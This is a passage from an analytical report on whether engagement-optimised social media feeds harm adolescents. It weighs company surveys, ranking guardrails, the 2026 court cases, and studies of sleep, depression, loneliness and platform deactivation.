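In one of two 2023 studies of teenagers, Meta followed 4,000 Americans over a school year. In early results, 37% reported low "attentiveness", meaning their Instagram use might be unintended or habitual, and 28% reported trouble with "capability", meaning confidence that they could control their use if they wanted to. Parental supervision was not associated with either answer. The other study surveyed 30,000 teenagers and as many adults in 12 countries. Nearly 40% of the teenagers reported low attentiveness on Instagram, and 20% reported low capability. Users with low attentiveness also reported 20% to 25% more interference with work, school or relationships.

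In YouTube's 2019 strategy paper, about 13% of users surveyed regretted how long they had stayed on YouTube in the past week, 23% said they were losing track of time there, and 20% said it had interfered with work, school or homework. Chapman and Steinberg give the age range for the regret figure as 13 to 24 in one place and 18 to 24 in another, so it shouldn't be treated as an estimate for adolescents. The 13% came to some 36 million people, so it must include users outside the United States.

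The evidence on TikTok is thinner. One of the plaintiffs' experts cites internal studies in which half of former users named time management as an issue and 23% said they had spent too much time on the app. Former users are more likely to have had such problems than people who stayed. In its wellbeing strategy, TikTok called compulsive use "rampant" but gave no percentage that could be compared with Meta's. Snap has no comparable surveys. Its head of user research testified that the company had never studied users' experience of addiction or anxiety.

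Answers like these are good evidence that many people feel they stay too long, but weaker evidence of why they do. In one Meta survey, 56% of teenagers on Instagram said it was difficult to manage their time on social media, but only 14% said Instagram made it worse. Apart from a pilot in which people gave up Facebook for a week, most of this research asked people about their use without changing it.

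Some Meta employees described the flaw in using time spent as a proxy. In December 2020 an economist on the company's data science team argued that maximising time spent encourages bad ranking, because a feed can increase it by spreading valuable content among filler. The economist would have been surprised if this didn't happen. A colleague with a doctorate in neuroscience replied that trying to increase sessions gave Meta a reason to make its product more addictive without making it much more valuable. Both were reasoning about incentives, and neither presented a test of whether Instagram's or Facebook's ranking had produced these effects.

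### A looser limit for teenagers

Meta checked proposed ranking changes against a safety guardrail. According to technical documentation cited in the brief, a change could worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but only 0.1% for users in general. Birnbaum, Meta's former expert, conceded that it was "intuitively plausible" to read this as protecting teenagers less than it should.

The gap may have a statistical explanation. A/B tests are noisier for smaller groups because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Teenagers are 18% of daily users, according to another Meta document, so the error for them would be 1/√0.18, or about 2.4, times the error for everyone, and 2.4 times 0.1% is 0.24%. This may be a coincidence, but if it is the explanation, staff set the limit to avoid false alarms, not because they had decided that teenagers' safety mattered less.

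The rule would still have exposed teenagers to more risk, whatever the motive. If a hundred changes each worsened the safety measure by the maximum allowed, it would end up about 27% worse for teenagers and 11% worse for users overall. According to an internal presentation, bullying, self-harm and violent content were all already more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. Meta could have reduced the noise by running longer tests or putting more teenagers in them.

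Guardrails on individual changes have another weakness. Birnbaum testified that Meta's systems score each post separately and don't consider the sequence. He accepted that a run of posts could be harmful even if none was a problem alone, and that content moderation couldn't solve this by itself. Listwise optimisation instead scores a set of posts together, and according to a Meta document, Kuaishou and others had used it successfully.

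### The companies' case

Much of this record is old, and the products have changed since. The clearest time targets date from 2015 and 2016, YouTube's survey dates from 2019, and many TikTok documents are undated. When Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt opened the company's defence against a group of states in Oakland in August 2026, he pointed to time-management tools from 2018 and to the special accounts for teenagers that Meta introduced in 2024. These changes are a good objection to using a 2015 email as evidence of what Instagram does today, but a less persuasive one to the evidence of what the companies knew, since Meta was still getting similar survey answers in 2023.

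The plaintiffs also chose what to quote. The Next Web describes a survey that both sides cited in Oakland. The states stressed that one in five teenagers felt worse after using Meta's apps, while Meta stressed that 41% felt positively. Snap likewise reports that over 90% of its users feel happy, connected and comfortable on Snapchat. But the companies hold the full studies and could publish them to correct any misleading selection.

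Some of the most quoted lines are just opinions, such as a chat in which two Meta researchers called Instagram a drug. A 2017 internal note is also weak evidence of what the company knew, because it relied on an intern's model. The intern asked whether Facebook had made people addicted, surveyed 1,300 users and estimated that nearly 200,000 could be called addicted. Mosseri declined to discuss it, later explaining that he couldn't meet every intern who contacted him.

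Schmidt also told the court there was "no dispute" that some users struggle, but argued that research shows no clear link between adolescents' use and lower wellbeing. Zuckerberg said people use Instagram more because it is valuable. That may be true of many users, but it doesn't explain why 38% of Instagram users in a nine-country survey said they had spent more time there than they would have liked.

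### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

The Los Angeles plaintiff was a young woman who had started using YouTube at age 6 and Instagram at 9. TikTok and Snap settled in January 2026, just before the trial. In March the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and that the design was a substantial factor in harming her. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and the award was $6 million.

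YouTube pointed out in its defence that she had averaged 29 minutes a day on its service. That is about a third of the 88 minutes that YouTube had recorded for American teenagers in 2019, so on time alone she was a light user. An average can hide months of heavy use or a habit of watching late at night, but 29 minutes still makes it hard to argue that long YouTube sessions caused most of the harm.

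In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, challenging the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed within days.

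In New Mexico, also in March, a jury found that Meta had broken state consumer protection law by failing to protect children from predators on its platforms. The Next Web puts the total damages at $942 million. That is far more than in the Los Angeles case, but the New Mexico case has less to do with session time.

The Oakland trial, where the email about teenagers' time was an exhibit, produced no verdict. Meta settled with the states on 26 August, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

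### What negligence says about an algorithm

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A civil jury only has to find that such a failure was more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. It doesn't have to find that anyone meant to cause harm, so the Los Angeles verdict is compatible with a recommendation engine that learned a shortcut nobody had noticed.

A "substantial factor" needn't be the only cause or even the largest. The 70% and 30% divide responsibility between two companies and don't measure how much of the young woman's distress came from social media. A finding about one person also doesn't give an average effect for teenagers, because a product could badly harm one user in a hundred and benefit the rest, and the harmed user could still win a case.

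The verdict is even less informative about ranking in particular, because the jurors judged it together with features such as autoplay. Plaintiffs in the United States also have a legal reason to concentrate on features, because a statute known as Section 230 protects websites from many claims over what their users post. Meta has relied on it to argue that any harm comes from content, not the platform. In the federal litigation, the school districts had to reserve for appeal their argument that ranking algorithms fall outside that protection.

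The jury therefore didn't need to determine what Instagram's engine had learned about a nine-year-old, or whether she would have spent less time on Instagram with a different feed. Answering the second question would take an experiment that ranks feeds differently for similar people.

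## Does it cost adolescents sleep?

Time on an app is most obviously harmful when it replaces sleep. TikTok, Meta and YouTube have all counted how many teenagers use their services late at night, and Chapman and Steinberg collected the figures from court documents.

| Service | Share of users | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 19% of those aged 13 to 15, 25% of those aged 16 and 17 | Activity between midnight and 5 a.m. |
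| Instagram | 11.7% of US teenagers | At least one late-night sign of problematic use |
| YouTube | 7% of teenagers | Viewing after midnight on school nights, 2019 |

The TikTok figures are very hard to interpret because they have no date or counting period. If every 16-year-old had a 1% chance of opening TikTok after midnight on any given night, about 26% would do so at least once in 30 nights. So the 25% could mean that a quarter of older teenagers use the app after midnight every night, or that only about 1% do on a typical night.

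Instagram looked for repeated short sessions, quick restarts, frequent checking of notifications and switching between products. A teenager who watched videos without a break from midnight to 3 a.m. might show none of these signs, so 11.7% isn't the share of teenagers who use Instagram at night. The earlier figure, that a third of late-night sessions started with a notification, isn't a share of teenagers either, and some of the teenagers who were notified were presumably already awake.

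YouTube's 7% leaves out weekends and doesn't show how long anyone watched. In a survey for the same strategy meeting, 30% of respondents said YouTube had cut into their sleep, but Chapman and Steinberg give inconsistent age ranges for this figure, as they do for the one on regret.

All three counts start at midnight, which excludes the 15-year-old in the first section, who scrolls in bed from 10:15 to 11:25 p.m. Minors' weekday use of Instagram peaks between 9 p.m. and midnight, so the counts probably miss much of the use that delays sleep.

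Bedroom cameras give better evidence about those hours. For *From dusk to dawn*, Brosnan, Meredith-Jones and colleagues (2025) filmed 83 New Zealanders aged 11 to 14 on four evenings each. In bed, before trying to sleep, 58% of them used a screen at least once. They did so on 36% of nights, for a median of 34.5 minutes, usually on a phone. About a third also used a screen after they had tried to sleep, mostly to listen to something.

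### How a phone could cost sleep

Researchers have proposed four ways that phone use could disrupt sleep. It can delay when someone tries to sleep (displacement). Exciting or upsetting content can keep them alert after they put the phone down. Notifications can wake them, and light from the screen can suppress melatonin, a hormone that helps to time sleep. *Longitudinal Between- and Within-Person Associations Among Screen Time, Bedtime, and Daytime Sleepiness* (Tkaczyk, Ksinan and Smahel, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing a substantial effect only for displacement and notifications.

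If a phone only displaces sleep, its user should start trying to sleep later but fall asleep as fast as usual. If light or excitement matters, she should lie awake for longer. In *Screen Use at Bedtime and Sleep Duration and Quality Among Youths*, Brosnan, Haszard and colleagues (2024) could separate these effects because cameras showed when participants closed their eyes and a wrist sensor showed when they fell asleep. For every extra 10 minutes on a screen in bed, participants tried to sleep 9 minutes later. They then fell asleep about 2 minutes faster, perhaps because they were more tired.

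The argument that screens delay sleep by keeping users alert rests partly on differences between activities. *The Impact of Social Media Use on Sleep and Mental Health* argues that interactive media such as messaging delay sleep more than passive viewing does. Brosnan and colleagues also found larger sleep losses with interactive use, but their participants put off trying to sleep for longer rather than taking longer to fall asleep. *How and when screens are used*, a survey of Norwegian university students, also favours displacement, in which screen time takes the place of sleep, because it didn't find the differences between activities that alertness should have produced.

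Light from evening screens reliably suppresses melatonin. But according to *Associations between habitual light exposure-related behaviors and sleep timing and sleep complaints*, some studies found no change in sleep once the light was off, and bright light earlier in the day seems to reduce the effect.

The evidence on notifications is weaker than Tkaczyk and colleagues' summary suggests. In *Bedtime screen use behaviors and sleep outcomes*, American early adolescents who left their phone's ringer on overnight had more trouble falling or staying asleep than those who turned their phones off. Families who insist on phones being off at night may well differ in other ways that affect sleep.

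Displacement is also the mechanism that session length affects most directly. If an engine keeps a girl watching in bed for another ten minutes, she tries to sleep ten minutes later, whatever the videos are about.

### Surveys

Most research on screens and sleep uses questionnaires. *Digital Devices Use and Sleep in Adolescents*, a review of earlier reviews, reports moderate evidence that adolescents who use screens at bedtime sleep less. The reviews it covers rated the evidence for smartphones from low to moderate. One of them pooled seven studies and found a correlation of −0.104 between smartphone use and sleep duration, so smartphone use accounted for about 1% of the variation in how long participants slept.

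*Adolescents’ interactive electronic device use, sleep and mental health*, a 2023 review by Dibben and colleagues, covers three experiments and 23 studies that followed adolescents over time. The results were largely inconsistent for device use in general, but more consistent for problematic use, pressure to reply to messages, and online bullying.

Adolescents also overestimate how long they sleep. *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring* cites a study by Lucas-Thompson and colleagues in which adolescents reported sleeping about 8.25 hours a night, while wrist sensors recorded about 6.9. This 81-minute gap is larger than any effect of screens reported below.

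### The same teenager on different nights

Another weakness of surveys is that poor sleepers may use their phones more because they can't sleep. Suppose an anxious boy sleeps for 7 hours and spends 90 minutes on his phone in bed, while a calmer boy sleeps for 8.5 hours and spends 30 minutes. Comparing them suggests that an extra hour on the phone reduces sleep by 90 minutes. But if neither boy sleeps less on nights when he uses his phone more, the phone may not be reducing their sleep.

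Within-person studies compare each participant's nights with one another. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Modest effects of daily screen time found on youth sleep* (2026) describes Bourke and colleagues' meta-analysis of 25 such studies, with 4,562 participants aged 3 to 25, 69% of them adolescents. On days with more screen time, people fell asleep slightly later. The correlation was 0.079, so screen time accounted for less than 1% of the variation in when they fell asleep. Total sleep did not change significantly.

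Timing seemed to matter more. Screen use after bedtime had a correlation of −0.092 with how well people felt they had slept, compared with −0.005 for use in the evening before bed. Both correlations were small, but the difference between them was statistically significant.

Brosnan and colleagues' 2024 analysis of the bedroom videos, which covers 79 of the participants over 323 nights, also found a difference between screen use before bed and in bed. An extra ten minutes of screen time in the two hours before bed made no difference to total sleep, but screen use in bed reduced sleep. On nights when participants used screens in the two hours before bed, they fell asleep 31 minutes later than on other nights but also woke 27 minutes later.

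| Ten more minutes in bed spent on | Fell asleep later by | Change in total sleep (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any screen activity | 7 minutes | −3 minutes (−6 to −1) |
| Passive use, such as watching films | 8 minutes | −4 minutes (−7 to 0) |
| Interactive use, such as games and messages | 10 minutes | −9 minutes (−16 to −2) |
| Social media, such as scrolling feeds | 7 minutes | −1 minute (−7 to 5) |

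The result for social media, the activity closest to this report's subject, is the least clear. Participants spent only about four minutes a night on it in bed, so the estimate is imprecise. On nights when they used it in bed, they fell asleep 38 minutes later but made up for much of the delay by waking 23 minutes later, which adolescents can't do when they have to get up for school.

At 3 minutes of sleep lost for every 10, her 70 minutes in bed would reduce her sleep by about 21 minutes a night, or an hour and three-quarters over five school nights. The interval runs from 7 to 42 minutes a night, and the calculation assumes that each minute in bed reduces sleep by the same amount. The participants averaged 7.2 hours of sleep by wrist sensor, below the 8 to 10 usually recommended for adolescents.

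The participants were 11- to 14-year-olds in one New Zealand city in 2021, and most of their parents were highly educated. The result for games comes from ten participants. The wider finding about use in bed is more reliable, because the recordings didn't depend on anyone's memory and 61 of the 79 participants said the cameras hadn't changed their behaviour.

Not every study that measures sleep with devices has found the same result. *Sleep and smartphone use* analysed data donated by iPhone and Apple Watch users, and found that more phone use in bed led to more sleep the same day. The researchers suggest that phones may help some people sleep, or that using a phone in bed makes sleep less restful, so people sleep longer. A simpler explanation may be that people who go to bed earlier have more time for both their phones and sleep. Brosnan and colleagues' participants had gone to bed 21 minutes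 earlier on nights when they watched or listened to something in bed.

Phone logs from university students also suggest that total hours are a poor guide to sleep loss. In *Associations Between Both Smartphone Addiction and Objectively Measured Smartphone Use and Sleep*, students who used their phones for at least 63 hours a week slept about 7 minutes less than the lightest users, who used them for up to 21 hours. Students who used them for 21 to 42 hours slept about 5 minutes more than the lightest users. Trouble controlling use, measured by a smartphone addiction questionnaire, was associated with 15 minutes less sleep, which made it a better predictor of short sleep than time on the phone.

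### When poor sleep comes first

Within-person studies rule out stable differences between people, such as one boy being more anxious than another, but not causes that change from night to night. For example, an argument with a friend might keep a girl awake, and she might scroll because she can't sleep. *Technology use as a sleep-onset aid* cites earlier studies suggesting that sleep problems lead people to use technology in the evening, and examines whether adolescents use apps to distract themselves from negative thoughts.

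The bedroom study partly avoids this problem. Its main estimate counts only screen use before a participant first tried to sleep, so it excludes scrolling by those who tried, failed and then picked up their phones. But a participant who already knows she isn't sleepy may scroll instead of trying to sleep, and the estimate would still count her scrolling as a cause of the delay.

Tkaczyk and colleagues tested both directions, from screen time to bedtime and the reverse, over a longer period. They surveyed 2,500 Czech adolescents, average age 13, three times at six-month intervals. Adolescents who had more screen time than usual for them in the first survey tended to have later bedtimes in the second. Those who had later bedtimes than usual for them in the second tended to have more screen time in the third. The standardised effects were both small, at 0.14 and 0.24, and their uncertainty intervals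 overlap, so the survey can't show which direction is stronger.

Staying awake later can also lead to more screen time, even without insomnia. Puberty shifts the body clock later, and a 14-year-old who isn't tired until eleven has more time in the evening to use her phone, which may then delay her sleep further. The survey found no sign that increases in an adolescent's screen time led to more daytime sleepiness, which is some evidence against large losses of sleep. But it measured all screens on a typical school day, including television, and relied on adolescents' own estimates.

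### Evenings without a phone

Researchers could settle the direction of causation by taking phones away in the evening and measuring sleep. The recent experiments are small and involve university students. In *Effects of a five-day evening smartphone restriction on sleep*, 28 physically active students avoided smartphones and similar devices after 6 p.m. for five days. The 14 who were least anxious about being without their phones slept 45 minutes longer than before, as measured by wrist sensors. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from joining a sleep study and trying to sleep well.

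*Progressive Smartphone Restriction Combined with Psychoeducational Guidance and Pre-Sleep Autonomic Regulation* randomised 30 students, who were about 22 years old, into two groups. Both groups restricted their phones in the evening, and one also got guidance and a breathing exercise. The trial can show whether the extra help improved sleep, but not how much sleep the students had lost to their phones.

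Tkaczyk and colleagues cite a research synthesis in which programmes to reduce screen use before bed modestly improved bedtime and sleep duration. That seems a better guide than the 45 minutes. Taking away a phone at six also removes messages from friends, games and the light of the screen, along with the feed.

### A minute at 1 a.m.

A minute at 1 a.m. adds as much to session time as one at 5 p.m., but a company's researchers may treat late-night use differently. TikTok used the label "unbalanced engagement" for people who spent more than 3.5 hours a day and two hours a night on the app. An internal YouTube presentation named late-night use as one of four behaviours behind most of the negative effects on wellbeing.

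A ranking system could also give late minutes less weight. In the earlier example with a like worth 60 seconds, clip A (30 seconds, 2% chance of a like) ranked just above clip B (24 seconds, 10% chance). If viewing after 23:00 counts for a quarter as much, A scores 7.5 + 1.2 = 8.7 and B scores 6 + 6 = 12, so B ranks first.

That change gives the girl a clip she is more likely to enjoy, but it doesn't help her stop. The weighting can help her stop if the engine credits each item with the viewing that follows it. Suppose that at 22:40 the engine can offer her either an 18-minute video, after which she will put the phone down, or the first of a run of half-minute clips. She has a 98% chance of carrying on after each clip, so by the earlier formula the run lasts 25 minutes on average. About 13.9 of those minutes fall before 23:00 and 11.1 after it.

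| Value of a minute after 23:00 | Score of the video | Score of the clips | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 25 | Clips |
| 0.5 | 18 | 19.4 | Clips |
| 0.25 | 18 | 16.6 | Video |
| −0.5 | 18 | 8.3 | Video |

The clips stay ahead unless a late minute is worth less than about 0.37 of an ordinary one, so a mild discount would not change the order.

Even if late-night minutes count for much less, an engine that scores items only by time will recommend the same things at 1 a.m. By then, the minutes for every item it could recommend are late, so all the scores shrink by the same proportion and the order stays the same. To favour stopping, the company would have to count late minutes against an item, but the engine could then score well by showing a teenager something unpleasant enough to make them leave.

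The company would also have to choose the hour. In the bedroom study it mattered whether participants were in bed, and they went to bed at 21:21 on average on weekdays and 21:59 at weekends. A cut-off at 23:00 would come too late for most of them, though it might suit a 17-year-old. (Night-time blocks and bedtime reminders, which act on the user instead of the ranking, come in a later section.)

### The phone, the app or the ranking?

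None of these sleep studies varied how a feed was ranked. Brosnan and colleagues suggest that recommendation algorithms and autoplay may partly explain why people who watch videos in bed sleep less, but they recorded what participants were doing and on which device, not how an app chose the videos. Their results could be much the same for a teenager watching a film she chose herself.

The experiments that changed ranking measured time in the app. SlateQ increased engagement at YouTube, and the celebrity bedtime videos raised night use on the Chinese platform. The Chinese experiment comes closest to showing that ranking can keep people up, because the company randomly chose whose feeds to change. But nobody measured how long those users slept, and some might have been awake on another app anyway.

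The two kinds of evidence together give a rough estimate. If a ranking change adds 1% to the girl's 70 minutes of watching in bed, she watches for another 42 seconds and, at the rate in the bedroom study, loses about 13 seconds of sleep. Neither she nor an A/B test would detect that loss in one teenager. The whole engine's effect on her sleep depends on how many of the 70 minutes she would have spent on a feed that wasn't optimized for session duration.

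## Does it isolate adolescents, or do isolated adolescents scroll more?

A longer session can displace time with other people as well as sleep. The 20 minutes that the 15-year-old spends on a video app at 16:30 probably don't cut into her sleep, but she might have spent them with a friend. This social displacement differs from isolation, which means having few contacts, and from loneliness, which is a feeling. A boy who skips football to scroll loses time with his friends, but he still has them and may not feel lonely. Loneliness can also occur without isolation, as when a girl swaps messages with forty people a day and still feels lonely.

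Most of the research measures something other than isolation, usually depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. An app could worsen any of these without affecting a teenager's friendships, for instance by making her sleep less.

### The dispute

The psychologist Jean Twenge told the US Senate Commerce Committee that American adolescents had taken a "triple hit" to their mental health: more time on devices, less time with friends in person and less sleep. Much of her case therefore rests on devices displacing friends and sleep. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue more broadly that the major platforms harm teenagers on a large enough scale to have helped cause the rise in depression since the early 2010s. They describe their essay as the case for the prosecution, but ask readers to judge it as a civil jury would.

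The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that the link between adolescents' technology use and their wellbeing was very small. The psychologist Candice Odgers has argued in *Nature* that where studies do find a link over time, it suggests that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

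Haidt and Rausch reply that the committee gave prominence to a misleading average. Jeff Hancock and colleagues had pooled 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and wellbeing, but their measure of wellbeing combined depression and anxiety with people's social lives. Taken separately, the correlations were 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. On the sceptical side, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three high-profile reports on the subject and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources (*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, 2026). Official reviews can evidently disagree because they draw on different studies.

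### How big is a correlation of 0.13?

Suppose we divide people into heavier-using and lighter-using halves, and separately into more depressed and less depressed halves. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.13 means that about 54 of every 100 heavier users are in the more depressed half, compared with 46 of every 100 lighter users. With a correlation of 0.01, both figures are almost exactly 50.

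Much the same relationship looks more alarming when the heaviest users are compared with the lightest. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds that Haidt and Rausch cite, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. Haidt and Rausch also cite a meta-analysis in which the odds of depression rose by 13% for each extra daily hour. At that rate, if 10% of non-users were depressed, about 17% of people who used social media for five hours a day would be.

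The relationship may not be linear, though. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) found that young people who used social media for less than an hour a day had the highest wellbeing, higher than those who didn't use it at all. Teenagers who stay off social media may be unusual in other ways, such as having few friends to follow. The report also found that wellbeing differed much more with sense of belonging than with social media use.

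### Following the same children

Correlations measured at one moment can't show whether social media use or low mood came first. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) used four yearly surveys of 11,876 American children who were 9 or 10 at the start. Like the within-person studies of sleep, it compared each child with their own usual level. When children used social media more than usual for them, they tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later, but having more symptoms than usual did not predict more use later.

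This counts against Odgers's explanation, but the effect was small. There was no clear effect in the first interval, and the standardised effects in the later two were 0.07 and 0.09. Symptom scores in the last survey averaged 1.7 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so a child whose use rose by one standard deviation would have scored less than a quarter of a point higher. Parents or carers rated the symptoms, and they may miss some of what a child feels. Nagata and colleagues also cite an Australian study that used the same method on data from 2013 to 2015 and found no effect in either direction.

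*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a study of 1,195 Melbourne pupils, compared adolescents who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one hour. A year later, about six more in every 100 had high depressive symptoms among the heavier users than among the lighter users. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

The evidence on loneliness supports both directions. *Loneliness and Problematic Media Use* (Fam and Männikkö, 2025) pooled 26 studies of 24,798 people, many of them students. Lonely people tended to have more problematic use later, meaning use they struggled to control, and people with problematic use tended to be lonelier later. The raw correlations were 0.28 and 0.29, but both fell to about 0.10 after adjustment for people's starting levels of loneliness and problematic use.

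The correction matters because people who struggle to control their use in autumn usually still do in spring. Let *a* be the correlation between autumn loneliness and spring use, *b* the correlation between autumn use and spring use, and *c* the correlation between loneliness and use in autumn. The corrected effect of loneliness on later use is

(a − b · c) / (1 − c²)

If *a* is 0.28, *b* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.30, the result is 0.10/0.91, or 0.11. In that case, most of the original correlation came from people who were already lonely in autumn.

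Even the corrected figure may be too high. The correction doesn't remove lasting differences between people, such as shyness, which could make someone both lonely and keen on screens. The published results were also skewed in a way that can arise when studies with weak findings go unpublished. Only four of the 26 studies covered social media specifically, and the rest covered gaming, smartphones or the internet in general.

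Results for problematic use can also differ from results for time. Remondi, La Tona and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms*, applied Nagata and colleagues' method to problematic use and found links in both directions. A sad teenager may find it harder to stop scrolling but spend little extra time on it, because homework and dinner interrupt her anyway.

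### Paying adults to leave

Experiments avoid the problem that people who use social media more may have been unhappier to begin with. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and others (2020) studied 2,897 American adults and paid some of them to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated it reported spending more time offline, including with family and friends. This is direct evidence that Facebook displaces offline time, but it is self-reported.

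*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger deactivation experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 US presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for just the first week. They then asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

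Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either change would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was statistically weaker, and no longer met the researchers' threshold after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

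The effect of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. They are the group in the study closest to adolescent girls, for whom Haidt and Rausch expect the most harm. But Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and with enough subgroups, one will often stand out by chance.

About a quarter of the participants also let the researchers record which apps they used. Those who left Facebook cut their total phone use by only 9 minutes a day, because other apps took up around three-quarters of the time they saved. Those who left Instagram did not measurably cut their phone use. More time with friends is therefore probably not why they felt slightly better.

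### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta ran its own experiment, Project Mercury, which became public when the school districts suing the company quoted it in court. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, Meta's researchers asked a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a week. Those who stopped "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to the documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Unlike the 2020 election study, Project Mercury measured loneliness.

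Meta ended the project without publishing it. HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reports that the company internally attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about Facebook, and has since said it stopped because the method was flawed. The objection has some force, because people know when they are taking a week off Facebook, and those who have read that it is harmful may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having their control group leave for a week as well, and found small effects.

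But the same objection applies to nearly every trial of this kind, and a company that believed the objection could have run a better study. One Meta researcher insisted at the time that the experiment showed a causal effect on social comparison. The quoted documents give no effect sizes, so outsiders can't tell whether the drop in loneliness was large enough to matter.

### Trials with younger people

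Pooling the smaller trials hasn't settled the argument. The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found that using social media less had an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Haidt and Rausch prefer a meta-analysis of 32 trials that found benefits of 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. They also cite a reanalysis of Ferguson's data in which people felt worse after breaks of less than a week but better after longer ones. Withdrawal could explain this, although the researchers divided the studies by length after the results were known.

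Few participants in these trials were at school. An exception is *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence*, which assigned 82 British pupils aged 13 to 18 either to carry on as normal or to give up smartphones and social media for 21 days, with or without a basic phone. Those who gave them up showed tentative improvements in sleep, depressive symptoms and stress, but these had disappeared two months later. Some also reported boredom and a fear of missing out. The trial was too small to give reliable estimates, with about 26 pupils in each abstaining group.

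The results for loneliness are inconsistent. In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues found that American undergraduates became less lonely when they limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes a day each. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes three studies, with 644 iPhone users under 30 in total, that failed to replicate this. Participants asked to cut down became no less lonely than the rest. However, only 10% of them kept to 30 minutes a day for even one week, so the studies mostly tested the effect of asking people to use less social media.

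Another trial, *Reducing social media use decreases loneliness regardless of gender*, did find a drop in loneliness among young people with anxiety and depression. The results may differ because of who took part, since distressed people may have more to gain from cutting back and more reason to comply.

*Social media detox and youth mental health* found large improvements in depression and anxiety after a week's break from social media, but no significant change in loneliness. Its participants, aged 21 on average, spent about 43 minutes more at home during the break, which makes it unlikely that they used the time to go out with friends. They had also chosen to take the break, and people who volunteer for one may be those who expect it to help. Psychologists interviewed for The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) said this self-selection leaves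 room for bias.

### The collective trap

All these trials remove one person from an app while her friends stay on it, so she loses their group chat as well as the feed. If everyone left together, they could make their plans some other way.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question about a deactivation that would include all participating students at the same university, which the researchers promised to carry out if two-thirds of the students there signed up. The answers could affect real payments, so students had a reason to be honest.

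*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while others stayed. But they would pay an average of $24 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $6 for everyone to leave Instagram. Among active users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram would have paid something for everyone to leave. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised the average payment for that platform from $24 to $43.

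If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a user, the present situation is worth −$24 to her. She would need $55 to leave alone, so these figures imply that being off the app while others are on it is worth $55 less, or −$79.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| She uses it, and so do the others | −$24 | −$6 |
| The others use it, and she doesn't | −$79 | −$53 |

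Each student is better off staying on the app, although they would all be better off if none of them used it. People can therefore use a product heavily, and demand a high price to give it up, even if it makes them worse off. When researchers asked people why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

Some of the students may simply have disliked big technology companies or other people's phone habits. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps, which students still valued highly when everyone would lose them. But only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they were probably more eager than average to get away from social media. *Adolescent Social Media Use and Welfare* is a registered survey experiment with similar questions for adolescents about giving up social media along with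 their class or school.

On these valuations, removing one student from TikTok would make her $55 worse off, while removing the whole campus would make her $24 better off. A trial that removed only one student would therefore get the direction of the campus-wide effect wrong. However, a dollar valuation is not a measure of mood. Allcott and colleagues' participants also wanted payment to leave, but on average they felt slightly better once they had, so people may overestimate how much they will miss.

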